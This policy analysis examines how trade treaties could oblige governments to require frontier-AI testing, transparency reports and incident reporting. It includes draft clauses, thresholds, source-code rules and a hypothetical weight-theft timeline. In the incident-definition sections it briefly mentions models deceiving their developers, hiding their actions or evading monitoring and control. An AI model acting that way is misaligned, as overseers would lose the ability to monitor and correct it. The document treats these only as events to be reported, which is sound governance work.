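A and B have much less to build on. B has no testing law, so recognition would have to wait until B legislates or funds an institute that developers agree to work with. Even the strongest existing institutes might fail the medicines criteria. The UK's AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models but cannot impose decisions on companies, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis. A and B could solve this by requiring the institute to test competently and letting another agency hold the legal powers.

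Article 22 of the EU–Korea agreement is a small step in this direction. The parties recognise that accepting each other's conformity assessment results can help digital trade, and they "shall endeavour to avail themselves" of mechanisms for doing so. They shall also endeavour to do this for services in "emerging areas of mutual interest". Including services matters because most customers use a frontier model as an online service, while Article 22 takes its definitions from the WTO's TBT Agreement, which covers goods.

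But Article 22 names no authorities and sets no criteria or dates. Either party could say that frontier AI is not an area of mutual interest. A later negotiator could attach a recognition annex to the article, but nearly all the work would be in writing that annex.

### What recognition would save

Suppose that developers release six frontier models a year in five countries, and that each country tests every model. The countries would carry out 30 evaluations a year. If they fully recognised each other's results, each model would need only one evaluation, and the total would fall to six, a reduction of 80 per cent. Since few people can do this work well, saving staff time may matter more than saving money.

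The real saving would be smaller. Each of the five countries would first have to assess the other four, 20 assessments in all, and then audit them from time to time. If each country also used its safeguard once a year to retest a model that another had tested, the number of tests would rise from six to 11.

Some testing would also stay national. CEPA points out that government institutes have access to national security information that developers lack, and A would be unlikely to give B its classified tests for knowledge of biological weapons. If half of the work in each evaluation stayed national, the five countries would do the equivalent of 18 full evaluations (15 for the national half and three for the shared half), which is still 40 per cent fewer than if they shared nothing.

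A bigger problem is that the calculation treats the 24 extra evaluations as worthless. Suppose, for illustration, that each institute has a 60 per cent chance of finding a dangerous flaw. A single evaluation would miss it 40 per cent of the time, but five independent evaluations would all miss it only about 1 per cent of the time. The true difference is smaller, because real institutes use similar methods and would tend to miss the same flaws. This creates a trade-off, since the common methods that make recognition possible also make shared blind spots more likely.

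A also has to know that the model on sale is the one B tested. A developer can retrain a model, change its filters or give it new tools between the test and the release. Under the medicines annex, European importers can skip their own tests of a drug only if each batch comes with a manufacturer's certificate. An AI agreement could require a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, a record of the filters and tools used in the test, and a new test after any significant change.

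### How close the public institutes are

The best evidence on common methods comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government institutes from ten jurisdictions, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK's institute (UK AISI), describes the network's third round of joint testing, which covered AI agents, models that plan and use tools to complete a task.

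In one half of the exercise, institutes from the UK, Australia and the EU gave two open models the same public sets of hacking tasks. They started from a common set-up, then each varied some of the settings. When the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, one model became less accurate, while the other's accuracy hardly changed. The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. So if B reported that a model could not carry out a cyberattack, A would need the logs to check that the test had worked.

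The other half, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Human reviewers and two AI judges assessed the same agents' behaviour. One judge disagreed with the humans about 23 per cent of the time and the other about 28 per cent, and the judges were more lenient in most languages. Two countries could therefore run the same test and reach different verdicts because one used human graders and the other used a model.

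The organisers cared more about methods than results, and these findings are useful for studying methods. But comparing methods on public benchmarks is a much smaller step than letting a model onto the market because another government has tested it.

In 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, on how to keep evaluations comparable when generating and scoring a model's outputs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators, and members still have to agree on further practices for agents. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold sensitive material such as datasets on biological weapons. That is sensible, but A would then have to take some of B's most important results on trust.

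The American institute is also a member, but its parent agency, NIST (2026), called the members' agreement that February a "preliminary consensus" and said the institute would continue to advocate for US interests.

The institutes are therefore moving towards shared methods for simpler tests, but have hardly begun to show that one can rely on another's judgement. A good next experiment would be for two of them to test the same unreleased model separately and compare the advice each would have given its government.

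### A forum for findings and methods

A forum is the easiest thing to agree on, and the EU–Korea agreement already has one. Under Article 14, the parties "shall exchange information on regulatory matters" in digital trade, including consumer protection and other matters relevant to the development of digital trade. The list doesn't mention AI, but the last category is broad enough to include it. Article 34 sets up a working group that meets once a year, or whenever either party asks.

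Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, propose much stronger trade agreements that would create a standing committee on AI to update technical annexes, interpret the treaty and conduct joint audits. The agreements would also set timetables for turning "endeavour" clauses into binding commitments and require governments to notify each other of AI safety incidents.

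The power to update annexes is probably the most valuable of these, because test methods go out of date much faster than governments can amend a treaty. B's legislature might reasonably object to officials changing the country's obligations without a vote. The treaty could meet that objection by letting the committee change test methods but not the duties.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Under Article 35 of the EU–Korea agreement, neither party has to provide confidential information if doing so would harm a company's legitimate commercial interests. Test results for an unreleased model would often fall under this exception, so a forum with similar terms could exchange only what developers had already published. An annual meeting would also not help in an emergency. The medicines annex is better in this respect because it requires each side to maintain an alert system that promptly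 warns the other about defects and recalls.

Institutes can do some of this without a treaty. The UK and Australian institutes have agreed to collaborate on evaluation practice and share research findings, according to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute*. A treaty would add an obligation to continue this work after a change of government or a budget cut.

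### A mixture for Country A

One agreement can combine all four routes, and A should probably use different ones for different duties. It could ask B to pass laws requiring published frameworks, model reports and incident reports, since these cost relatively little and several jurisdictions already require them. An alert system would then let each government warn the other about serious incidents.

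Testing is harder because B may have nobody to do it. A could protect its right to test imported models, use the forum to develop common methods, and set a date for deciding whether to add a recognition annex. If B refuses to legislate, A can still get the testing right and the forum, but models that never leave B will stay out of reach.

### Relying on a large market instead

A could also skip the treaty. When a large market regulates a product, foreign companies often follow its rules everywhere because running two versions costs more than running one, and other governments sometimes copy the law. This is known as the Brussels effect. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the EU's data protection law as the clearest example. Apple, Google and other companies adopted its privacy rules to keep their access to Europe, and the paper reports that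 the law has affected company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries.

There is good reason to expect something similar with AI safety. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must get an outside evaluation unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Once a company has paid for an evaluation, its findings apply to the same model in every country. Anyone in B can also read a framework that the company publishes for California. Neither the EU nor California had to offer B anything in return.

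The effect is weaker for other duties. A company can switch on a safety filter in Europe and leave it off in B. Incident reports go to the regulator that requires them, so B's government may not learn of the incidents. A company can also launch elsewhere first or stay out of the strict market, and the privacy precedent provides little evidence of how often AI developers would do either.

The approach also depends on the size of A's market. The EU can expect companies to adapt to its rules, but a country with 2 per cent of a developer's customers might lose access to the model. If A is large, the protected right to regulate complements its own law, because it stops B from using the trade agreement to challenge that law. A smaller A has more reason to seek promises from B or to act together with other countries.

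### Certifying countries and restricting trade

Trager and colleagues propose a much stronger system. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or models, after checking that they had adopted minimum safety standards and could enforce them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

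The idea comes partly from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and can bar the airlines of countries that do not from operating in the US.

Certification has two big advantages over an ordinary trade clause. It covers a country's whole regulatory system, so the standards could apply to a model before anyone exports it. It also makes enforcement the default, because a country would have to put the trade restrictions into its own law to get certified. Normally each government would rather leave punishing violators to others. National regulators would still inspect their own companies, which reduces the risk of leaking technical secrets to foreigners.

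Similar systems have changed government behaviour. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent of countries in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. They acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the figures are better evidence that governments changed their rules than that laundering fell.

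The import ban is the weakest part of the proposal. Customs officers can stop an aircraft more easily than a download, and Trager and colleagues accept that controlling software would be difficult. Tracing AI through supply chains looks harder still. If an engineer used an uncertified model to write the control software for a washing machine, the ban would seem to cover the machine itself. Because so many companies now use AI to write code, governments would have to narrow the rule drastically or enforce it selectively, and selective enforcement would invite a challenge under WTO law.

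Powerful countries also disagree about regulation and may suspect international monitors of spying on their leading companies. If a major market left the agreement, others might follow. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller club of aligned countries could start sooner and share information more freely, though other countries would see it as less legitimate.

A could assess B's regulatory system without banning imports if it fails. The medicines annex already works roughly this way. A country whose inspectorate fails the assessment can keep exporting medicines, but the importing side continues to inspect the factories itself.

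## Writing the three duties as treaty clauses

A treaty binds governments, so every clause that Country A drafts must commit each government to imposing a rule on companies. Under Article 40 of the European Union's digital trade agreement with Korea, the agreement itself imposes no obligations on companies or individuals. Rules for companies come instead through Article 38, which requires each party to take whatever measures it needs to meet its own obligations.

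The incident-reporting clause should begin "Each Party shall require frontier developers to". If A instead proposed "Each Party shall report serious AI incidents to the other Party", B could comply without learning of any incidents, because no law makes B's developer tell B's government about them. The clause should also give B time to pass such a law, perhaps two years. Without a transition period, B would be in breach on the first day, which would give it a good reason to insist on weaker wording.

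The draft clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any agreement. The weak versions are close to what governments sign today.

### Which models and developers to cover

Current laws use two measures, computation and revenue, and a drafter could add a third, capability.

A computation threshold is based on the number of operations used in training. The EU sets it at 10^25 and the three American states at 10^26. Its main advantage is that a developer knows before training begins whether the law will apply. But the figure goes out of date. More models cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper, including some that nobody is worried about, while better training methods reduce the computation a dangerous model needs, so it can fall below the threshold.

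Suppose, for illustration, that a worrying ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today and that this requirement halves every year. A model with the ability is now above the American threshold of 10^26. In a year, a new model with the ability would need exactly 10^26 operations, so laws that cover only models "greater than" that figure would not cover it. In two years, such a model would need 5 × 10^25, half the threshold.

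The rule for counting training operations matters as much as the threshold. The New York State Legislature's RAISE Act counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as those in the original training run. If a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. If B copied the threshold without the counting rule, a developer could stay under it by training in stages.

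Revenue is easier to check, because large companies have audited accounts. The American laws set the line at $500 million a year and include the revenue of affiliated companies. But a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its models can do. A start-up with rich investors, or a state laboratory, could train a frontier model while selling almost nothing. A treaty also has to deal with exchange rates. If B's company earns 5 billion crowns, its revenue is $500 million at 10 crowns to the dollar but only $400 million at 12.5. A should therefore use computation to decide who is covered, and revenue only to decide who owes the fullest duties, as California does.

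A capability test would cover, for example, any model that can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. This is closest to what A cares about. But A needs the clause to settle which models must be tested, and nobody knows whether a model has such a capability until someone has tested it.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* provides useful criteria for choosing between these measures. It requires the department to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify which developers it covers. A capability test does poorly on all three criteria. A definition based on computation does well on the first two but poorly on the third, because outsiders rarely know how much computing a company has used.

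It is probably best to set a computation threshold and also let regulators designate models below it. Under the EU's AI Act, computation above a threshold already creates a presumption of systemic risk, which leaves room for other evidence.

The clause also needs a territorial link. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's has no such limit. New York also exempts universities doing academic research. A would want B to cover every developer that trains or runs a frontier model in B, even if nobody outside the company can use the model.

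The treaty's general scope article could defeat this. The EU–Korea agreement applies to government measures "affecting trade enabled by electronic means". If A and B used the same wording, B could argue that a rule about an unreleased model doesn't affect trade and so falls outside the treaty. The coverage clause should rule out that argument.

> *Weak illustration.* The Parties recognise the importance of addressing risks from advanced AI models.

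> *Strong illustration.* This Chapter covers any AI model above the computation threshold in Annex 1, and any other model that a Party's regulator designates because its capabilities are comparable. It applies whether or not the developer has released the model. Each Party shall apply the laws required by this Chapter to every developer that trains or operates such a model in its territory.

### Updating the figures

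Thresholds can change quickly, as they did in New York. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendment dropped the cost test. It also defined large developers by revenue instead of computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A treaty that copied the December text would have been out of date in 14 weeks, before the law took effect.

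Legislatures can be reluctant to let officials change these definitions. An early version of SB 53 would have allowed California's attorney general to update the definition of a foundation model, the broad category that includes frontier models. Lawmakers removed that power, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The Department of Technology will review the definitions every year, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. B's lawmakers may be even less willing to give that power to a committee of trade officials.

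Trade agreements have a way to make small changes without a new treaty. Article 19 of the EU–Korea agreement deals with "single windows", which let traders submit customs papers at one electronic entry point. A specialised customs committee can propose decisions on how to implement the article, and the Trade Committee, where the two sides meet, can adopt them. A and B could put their thresholds in an annex, ask a committee of AI officials to propose changes and let the main trade committee adopt them. The treaty would have to expressly give the main trade committee the power to amend the annex, because a power to implement an article may not include a power to amend.

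Such a committee normally needs both governments to agree, so B could block every change. For a similar problem, the EU–Korea agreement lets either side ask at any time to review the list of banned data restrictions. The other side must give the request "sympathetic consideration", which in practice is only a promise to listen. A stronger answer is a default rule that applies when the committee can't agree, with limits that reassure B's legislature.

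> *Weak illustration.* The Parties may review this Chapter from time to time.

> *Strong illustration.* The Committee shall review Annex 1 every year. It may change the computation threshold to any figure between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. If the Committee does not confirm or change the threshold for two years, the lower of the thresholds in the Parties' laws shall apply, subject to a minimum of 10^25 operations.

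If A lowers its threshold to 5 × 10^25 and B stays at 10^26, then after two years of deadlock 5 × 10^25 would become the treaty's figure and B would have to change its law. B may well refuse to sign a treaty with that clause. A could settle for a default that keeps the old figure but still lets either regulator designate individual models.

### Evaluation

A's law assigns testing to a public institute, and B may not have one. The clause could let B designate its own public body, a private evaluator independent of the developer, or an institute in another country. Using A's institute would be cheapest for B, but B's developer might reasonably object to showing an unreleased model to a foreign government.

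A duty that applies "before release" needs a definition of release. The RAISE Act treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it, but excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Without that exclusion, giving a model to the tester would count as releasing it.

A test before release also comes too late for some risks, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". A treaty could make extensive internal use a second trigger for testing. The annex would have to define "extensive", perhaps as use by more than 100 employees or any use in which the model changes the company's systems without human approval.

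Model updates raise the same problem. The RAISE Act lets developers decide, in their own frameworks, when a modified model is different enough to need a new transparency report. This rule is lenient, and it would be even more lenient if applied to testing. A simple alternative is to require a new test when further training adds more than a tenth of the computation used in the original training, or when the developer gives the model new tools.

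The tester needs a deadline too. Otherwise, an understaffed institute could hold up a release indefinitely, and B would suspect A of using safety to delay a competitor. Thirty days with one extension seems reasonable, although an understaffed institute would then let some models through untested.

The strong draft below specifies the level of access required, including switching off filters and retraining the model on the developer's own machines, so that a developer can't offer only the interface its customers use. It avoids mentioning source code because many digital trade agreements stop governments from demanding it.

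To deal with a bad result, A could borrow a sequence of steps from the EU's Code of Practice. As Kyrychenko and colleagues describe it, a company that finds a model's risk unacceptable withholds, recalls or restricts the model, then adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. But the company applies its own criteria, and a treaty needs someone else to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Test methods are not yet good enough to require B to ban any model that fails, because the verdict can still depend on whether a person or an AI model does the grading. It is better to require that B's regulator have the power to stop a release and that it explain its decision in writing, so that A can see whether B is ignoring its own testers.

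> *Weak illustration.* The Parties shall endeavour to encourage the evaluation of advanced AI models, where appropriate.

> *Strong illustration.* Each Party shall prohibit a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it extensively internally, before an independent body designated by that Party has had 30 days to test it for the risks in Annex 2. The Party may extend this period once, by 30 days. The developer shall let the body test the model without its usual filters and, on the developer's machines, retrain it and examine its internal activity. If the body finds a serious risk, the regulator shall decide within 10 days whether to prohibit or restrict release, and shall give written reasons to the developer and to the other Party's regulator.

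The weak version has three loopholes. B only has to try, the goal is only to encourage, and B decides when encouragement is appropriate. A minister's speech would probably satisfy the clause.

### What developers publish and what they may withhold

The transparency clause is the easiest to make strong because A's duty resembles laws already in force elsewhere, but A still has to specify the contents.

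Under the RAISE Act, every frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" with each new model. A smaller developer's report need only list its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A could not tell from this list whether the model is dangerous. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. If the treaty required only "a transparency report for each model", B could comply by requiring just the shorter list.

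The framework needs the same care. New York lists ten topics it must cover, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of internal use. A developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The publication rule is worth copying because without it a company could quietly weaken its framework just before a risky release.

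Any publication duty needs exceptions, since a full account of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon. New York lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public, weaken the company's own cyber defences, harm American national security or break another law. They must keep the original for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. A treaty would have to settle whose national security counts. If B's developers may redact for B's security, they might remove information about exactly the military capabilities that worry A.

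The more serious weakness is that requiring developers to keep an unredacted original does not ensure that anyone else reads it. Signatories to the EU's Code send the AI Office an unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. A treaty can combine the two approaches, so that the public reads the redacted version and B's regulator gets the full one. Similarly, large developers in New York confidentially send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another schedule the state agrees to.

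> *Weak illustration.* Each Party shall encourage developers to be transparent about the safety of their AI models, as appropriate.

> *Strong illustration.* Each Party shall require the developer of a covered model to publish a safety framework and, no later than the day of release, a report on the model. The report shall give the results of tests for the risks in Annex 2 and describe the safeguards in place. A developer may withhold a passage only to protect a trade secret or to prevent misuse of the model or an attack on it. A developer that withholds a passage shall state the reason, send the full text to the regulator within five working days and keep that text for five years.

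A doesn't need B's government to forward the public documents, since anyone can read them online. B's regulator would keep the unredacted versions, which should make this clause easier for B's developer to accept than the testing clause.

### Defining an incident

The California and New York laws list four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if someone was hurt, and a catastrophic risk counts only once it has caused harm. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, is the only one that covers near misses.

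This may suit a legislature that wants few reports. It suits A badly, because A wants a warning while it can still act, before stolen weights have hurt someone.

Vague wording would be no better. If B had to require reports of "serious AI incidents" but the term was left undefined, its developer could, without lying, call a theft a security matter and a model hiding its actions a software bug, and report neither to the regulator.

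Little evidence exists yet on how many reports the narrow definition produces. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual summary from 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's first is due a year later. Nearly empty summaries could mean that few incidents happened or that the definition missed them. A should read the summaries before it settles its own wording.

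A broad definition also has drawbacks. If the definition covered any unauthorised access to weights, a developer would have to report an employee who opened the wrong folder. A better test is whether the weights were "copied or altered". The drafter should also exclude behaviour that testers provoke on purpose, as both laws do for deception, because developers would otherwise have a reason to test less.

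### Fifteen days or 72 hours

A's law allows 15 days, as California's does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 also set 72 hours, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* calls that timeline "aggressive". The 15-day period seems to have been part of the compromise that got California's SB 53 passed.

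When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. In the California text that Counsel Stack reproduces, it starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a cautious legal department could say that the company had discovered nothing until its investigation was finished. The start of New York's 72 hours is much harder to postpone, because it comes when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has.

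An early report need not contain much, which weakens the usual argument for 15 days, that early reports contain mistakes. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A company can write that in an afternoon, and both laws let it file an amended report later. Both laws already set a separate 24-hour limit for emergencies.

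A two-stage rule would work best, with a short notice after 72 hours and a full report after 15 days. But A's own law requires only the full report. Trade commitments usually bind both sides, so A would have to amend its law before asking B for the 72-hour notice. Developers with models in New York or Illinois will need a 72-hour procedure anyway, which should reduce opposition in A.

> *Weak illustration.* Each Party shall endeavour to promote the reporting of serious AI incidents.

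A strong incident-reporting clause could read: "Each Party shall require developers to notify its regulator within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that (a) someone has copied or altered the weights of a covered model without permission; (b) a covered model has evaded its developer's monitoring or control, other than in a test designed to provoke this; or (c) a covered model has materially contributed to a death, a serious injury or damage above the figure in Annex 1. If people are in imminent danger, the limit is 24 hours. The developer shall send a full report within 15 days of having those grounds."

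### Precedents for passing a warning to another government

A report helps A little if B's regulator doesn't pass it on. When a model is offered only in B, A depends on that regulator for the warning. Governments have made similar arrangements to pass on warnings about cyberattacks, unsafe products and, very recently, AI.

Treaty language on cyber incidents is weak, which limits its use as a model for AI incidents. Under Article 21 of the EU–Korea agreement, the parties "shall endeavour" to collaborate against intrusions and malicious code that affect their networks, to address incidents in a timely manner, and to share information "for awareness and best practices". The article sets no deadline, names no contact, and does not require either side to report any particular incident. Nobody has used it, because the agreement is not yet in force. The article would also miss many AI incidents,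 since a model can deceive its developer without anyone intruding into a network.

Product safety agreements include firmer wording, such as the compulsory alert system in the medicines annex between the EU and the US. Inspectors in both places already had the legal power to get this information from manufacturers, so the annex only had to connect two working systems. For consumer products, the EU–Canada trade agreement of 2016 makes sharing optional. Under Article 21.7, the two sides "may" give each other selected information from their alert systems, and officials needed a separate administrative arrangement to put this into practice. For AI, B would have to build a system before A could connect to it.

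The United States and China announced the most prominent AI channel in September 2026. The White House statement calls it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But the commitment as announced doesn't define an incident or set a deadline. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and on 12 November the governments were still developing the channel (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

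Older hotlines between the two countries give reason for doubt. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that American calls went unanswered after the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A later telephone link between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which would use up two-thirds of a 72-hour deadline.

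Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that the two countries can sustain such arrangements when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* emphasizes institutions more. It warns that unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process". A and B are presumably on better terms than the United States and China, but each government would still need someone on duty who knows what counts as an incident and has authority to pass the report on.

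### Stopping confidentiality rules from emptying the duty

Suppose A wins a clause that requires B to pass on every notice. If the rest of the treaty resembled the EU–Korea agreement, B could still cite three provisions to justify refusing.

The most obvious exception is Article 35, which covers commercially sensitive information and would also limit what a forum could exchange. It also covers confidential information whose disclosure would impede law enforcement or be contrary to the public interest. News that a developer has lost its weights would almost always harm the developer, so the exception would be strongest for the incidents that A most needs to know about.

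The third paragraph of Article 27, on financial regulation, is less visible. It states that nothing in the agreement requires a party to disclose "confidential or proprietary information in the possession of public entities". A tribunal might apply this only to finance because of where it appears, although its wording is not restricted to finance.

Article 2 excludes data held by a government, and measures related to such data, from the whole agreement. This exclusion covers a report in the files of B's regulator. The Digital Cooperation Organization's model agreement has such an exclusion too, and according to its commentary, other modern digital trade agreements contain similar provisions.

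A clause can deal with all three by stating that they do not apply to incident notices. Article 2 itself sets a precedent by making an exception for the article on open government data.

B will want something in return, because A would now hold its developer's secrets. The EU–Korea agreement would not protect them well. Article 35 requires each side to respect the confidentiality of information that the other submits to the working group or to the trade and customs committees, but it does not mention information that one regulator sends directly to another. The incident clause therefore needs its own confidentiality rule. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and A could promise the same protection for B's reports.

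A should also check what its own regulator may send abroad. New York's office may forward reports to "other governmental entities", which could be read to include foreign regulators, while California's list has no foreign recipients. Neither law requires officials to forward anything.

> *Weak illustration.* The Parties may share information about AI incidents, subject to their laws and to the protection of confidential information.

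> *Strong illustration.* A regulator that receives a notice or full report shall send it to the other Party's regulator within 24 hours. This Agreement's provisions on confidential information and on data held by a Party do not excuse a failure to do so. The receiving regulator shall exempt the document from public disclosure, use it only to protect public safety, and not show it to any competitor of the developer. Each Party shall name a contact point available at all times.

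### One incident from start to finish

Suppose the strong clauses have been in force since January 2028. B's developer offers a model only in B, so A's law does not apply to it. In March, a thief copies the model's weights.

| Date in 2028 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 March | The developer's security staff notice an unusually large transfer from a server that holds the weights. |
| Wednesday 8 March, 10:00 | Server logs indicate that an outsider has copied the weights. The developer now has reasonable grounds for belief, and the 72 hours begin. |
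| Friday 10 March, 15:00 | The developer notifies B's regulator, 19 hours before the deadline. |
| Saturday 11 March, 11:00 | B's duty officer sends the notice to A's contact point, four hours before the deadline. |
| Saturday 11 to Monday 13 March | A's regulator warns its cybersecurity agency and asks B's testers what the model can do without its filters. |
| Thursday 23 March | The developer sends B's regulator a full report on how the thief got in. |
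| Friday 24 March | A's regulator receives the full report. |

A therefore hears of the theft three days after the developer has good evidence of it. With a single 15-day deadline, the developer could wait until 23 March to tell B, and A might not hear until 24 March, 13 days later than in the table. If B only "may" share the report, A might learn of the theft at the working group's next annual meeting or from news reports.

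Under the definition in the California and New York laws, none of these dates would matter, because nobody has been hurt and the developer would have nothing to report. The dates also wouldn't matter if the treaty required only the governments to report, because B's regulator would never have received the notice.

Even the strong version depends on someone noticing the transfer on 6 March. If the developer kept poor logs and didn't discover the theft until June, A would not hear about it until June. A shorter deadline would not help, but the framework clause might, if Annex 2 listed theft of weights as a risk and testers checked the developer's security before release.

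## Checking the draft against source-code protections

Many digital trade agreements bar governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, but a thorough safety test requires examining closely how a model works. The draft evaluation clause doesn't mention source code, but B's developer could still argue that the access it requires amounts to a demand for source code. Whether that argument would succeed depends largely on which treaty A has signed.

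Source-code articles protect only foreign-owned software. B can demand code from its own developer without breaking any promise to A, so most of what A wants from B's legislature raises no problem. Problems arise when A tests a model that B's developer wants to sell in A, or when B tests a model that a company from A runs in B. Operating through a local subsidiary would not necessarily avoid them, because the foreign parent may still own the software.

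### The parts of a source-code article

Governments wrote these articles to prevent forced disclosure, in which a country makes foreign companies hand over their code as a condition of entering its market. The Trans-Pacific Partnership was the first American trade agreement to contain such a commitment, according to National Law Review's *TPP's Electronic Commerce Chapter*. In Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015), lawyers from the Software Freedom Law Center traced the text to a Japanese proposal leaked from talks on services. The lawyers thought other governments had accepted it because those governments did not expect anyone to make such demands.

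The CPTPP kept the article, which Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* reproduces. It bars members from requiring access to source code, or its transfer, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using another member's software. Later agreements started from this rule and changed parts of it. The table compares the CPTPP wording with that of four later agreements. The texts come from International Trade Administration's *Chapter 19 Digital Trade* (2023) for USMCA, the UK government's *Chapter 12 Digital Trade* for UK–India, India's Department of Commerce's *Chapter 9 Digital Trade* (2026) for India–EU, and the European Union's agreement with Korea.

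| | CPTPP 14.17 | USMCA 19.16 | UK–India 12.15 | India–EU 9.9 | EU–Korea 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Source code of mass-market software, except in critical infrastructure | Source code, and algorithms expressed in it | Source code, and algorithms embedded in it | Source code | Source code |
| Which demands it bans | Those made a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | The same | All | Those made a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use | The same as India–EU |
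| Who may still demand access | No regulator | Regulators and courts | Regulators, courts, tribunals and designated conformity assessment bodies | The same, plus law enforcement | Regulators, law enforcement, courts and conformity assessment bodies |
| When | Not applicable | For a "specific" investigation, inspection or similar procedure | To further an investigation, inspection or similar procedure, or after one | During such procedures, including as a condition of sale | During such procedures, before or after sale |
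| Required purpose | Not applicable | None beyond the procedure itself | None beyond the procedure itself | Compliance with laws that have a legitimate public aim | The same as India–EU |

The India–EU text is the version published before legal revision, so its wording may still change.

The CPTPP's limit to "mass-market" software is hard to apply to AI because, as National Law Review notes, the treaty doesn't define the term. A chatbot with millions of users would probably qualify. A model licensed to a few banks might not, and it is unclear how a tribunal would classify a model used only inside the company that built it. The other four articles have no such limit.

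The phrase "as a condition for" sale or use gives A some room under the CPTPP and USMCA. It clearly covers a law that keeps a model off the market until the developer hands over its code. It may not cover a law that requires all developers to produce code on request and fines those that refuse, but leaves their products on sale. If the fine were large enough, however, a tribunal could reasonably treat it as a condition in practice.

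The UK–India article has no trigger, so this argument would not work there. It also would not work under the EU's 2026 agreement with Australia, reproduced in the World Trade Institute's *Australia* (2026). These newer agreements therefore ban more demands than USMCA does, and governments have to rely more on the exceptions.

An online model is probably covered too, even though its software never leaves the developer's servers. A might also argue that nobody imports or buys that software, but "use" is on the list as well, and a person in A who types a question into a chatbot is presumably using software. The EU–Australia agreement removes any doubt with a footnote defining "software" to include software used to supply services.

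### Inspecting code before a model goes on sale

A's testing duty applies before release, so the most important thing about the exceptions is when they apply. USMCA lets a regulator obtain code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". A wants to test every frontier model, so the legal question is whether a routine test counts as "specific".

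A would say it can, because each test examines one named model from one named developer. B would reply that this reading makes the ban ineffective, since a government that wanted code from every importer could call each demand an examination. B takes "specific" to mean that the regulator has a reason to look at this company in particular, such as a complaint or an accident.

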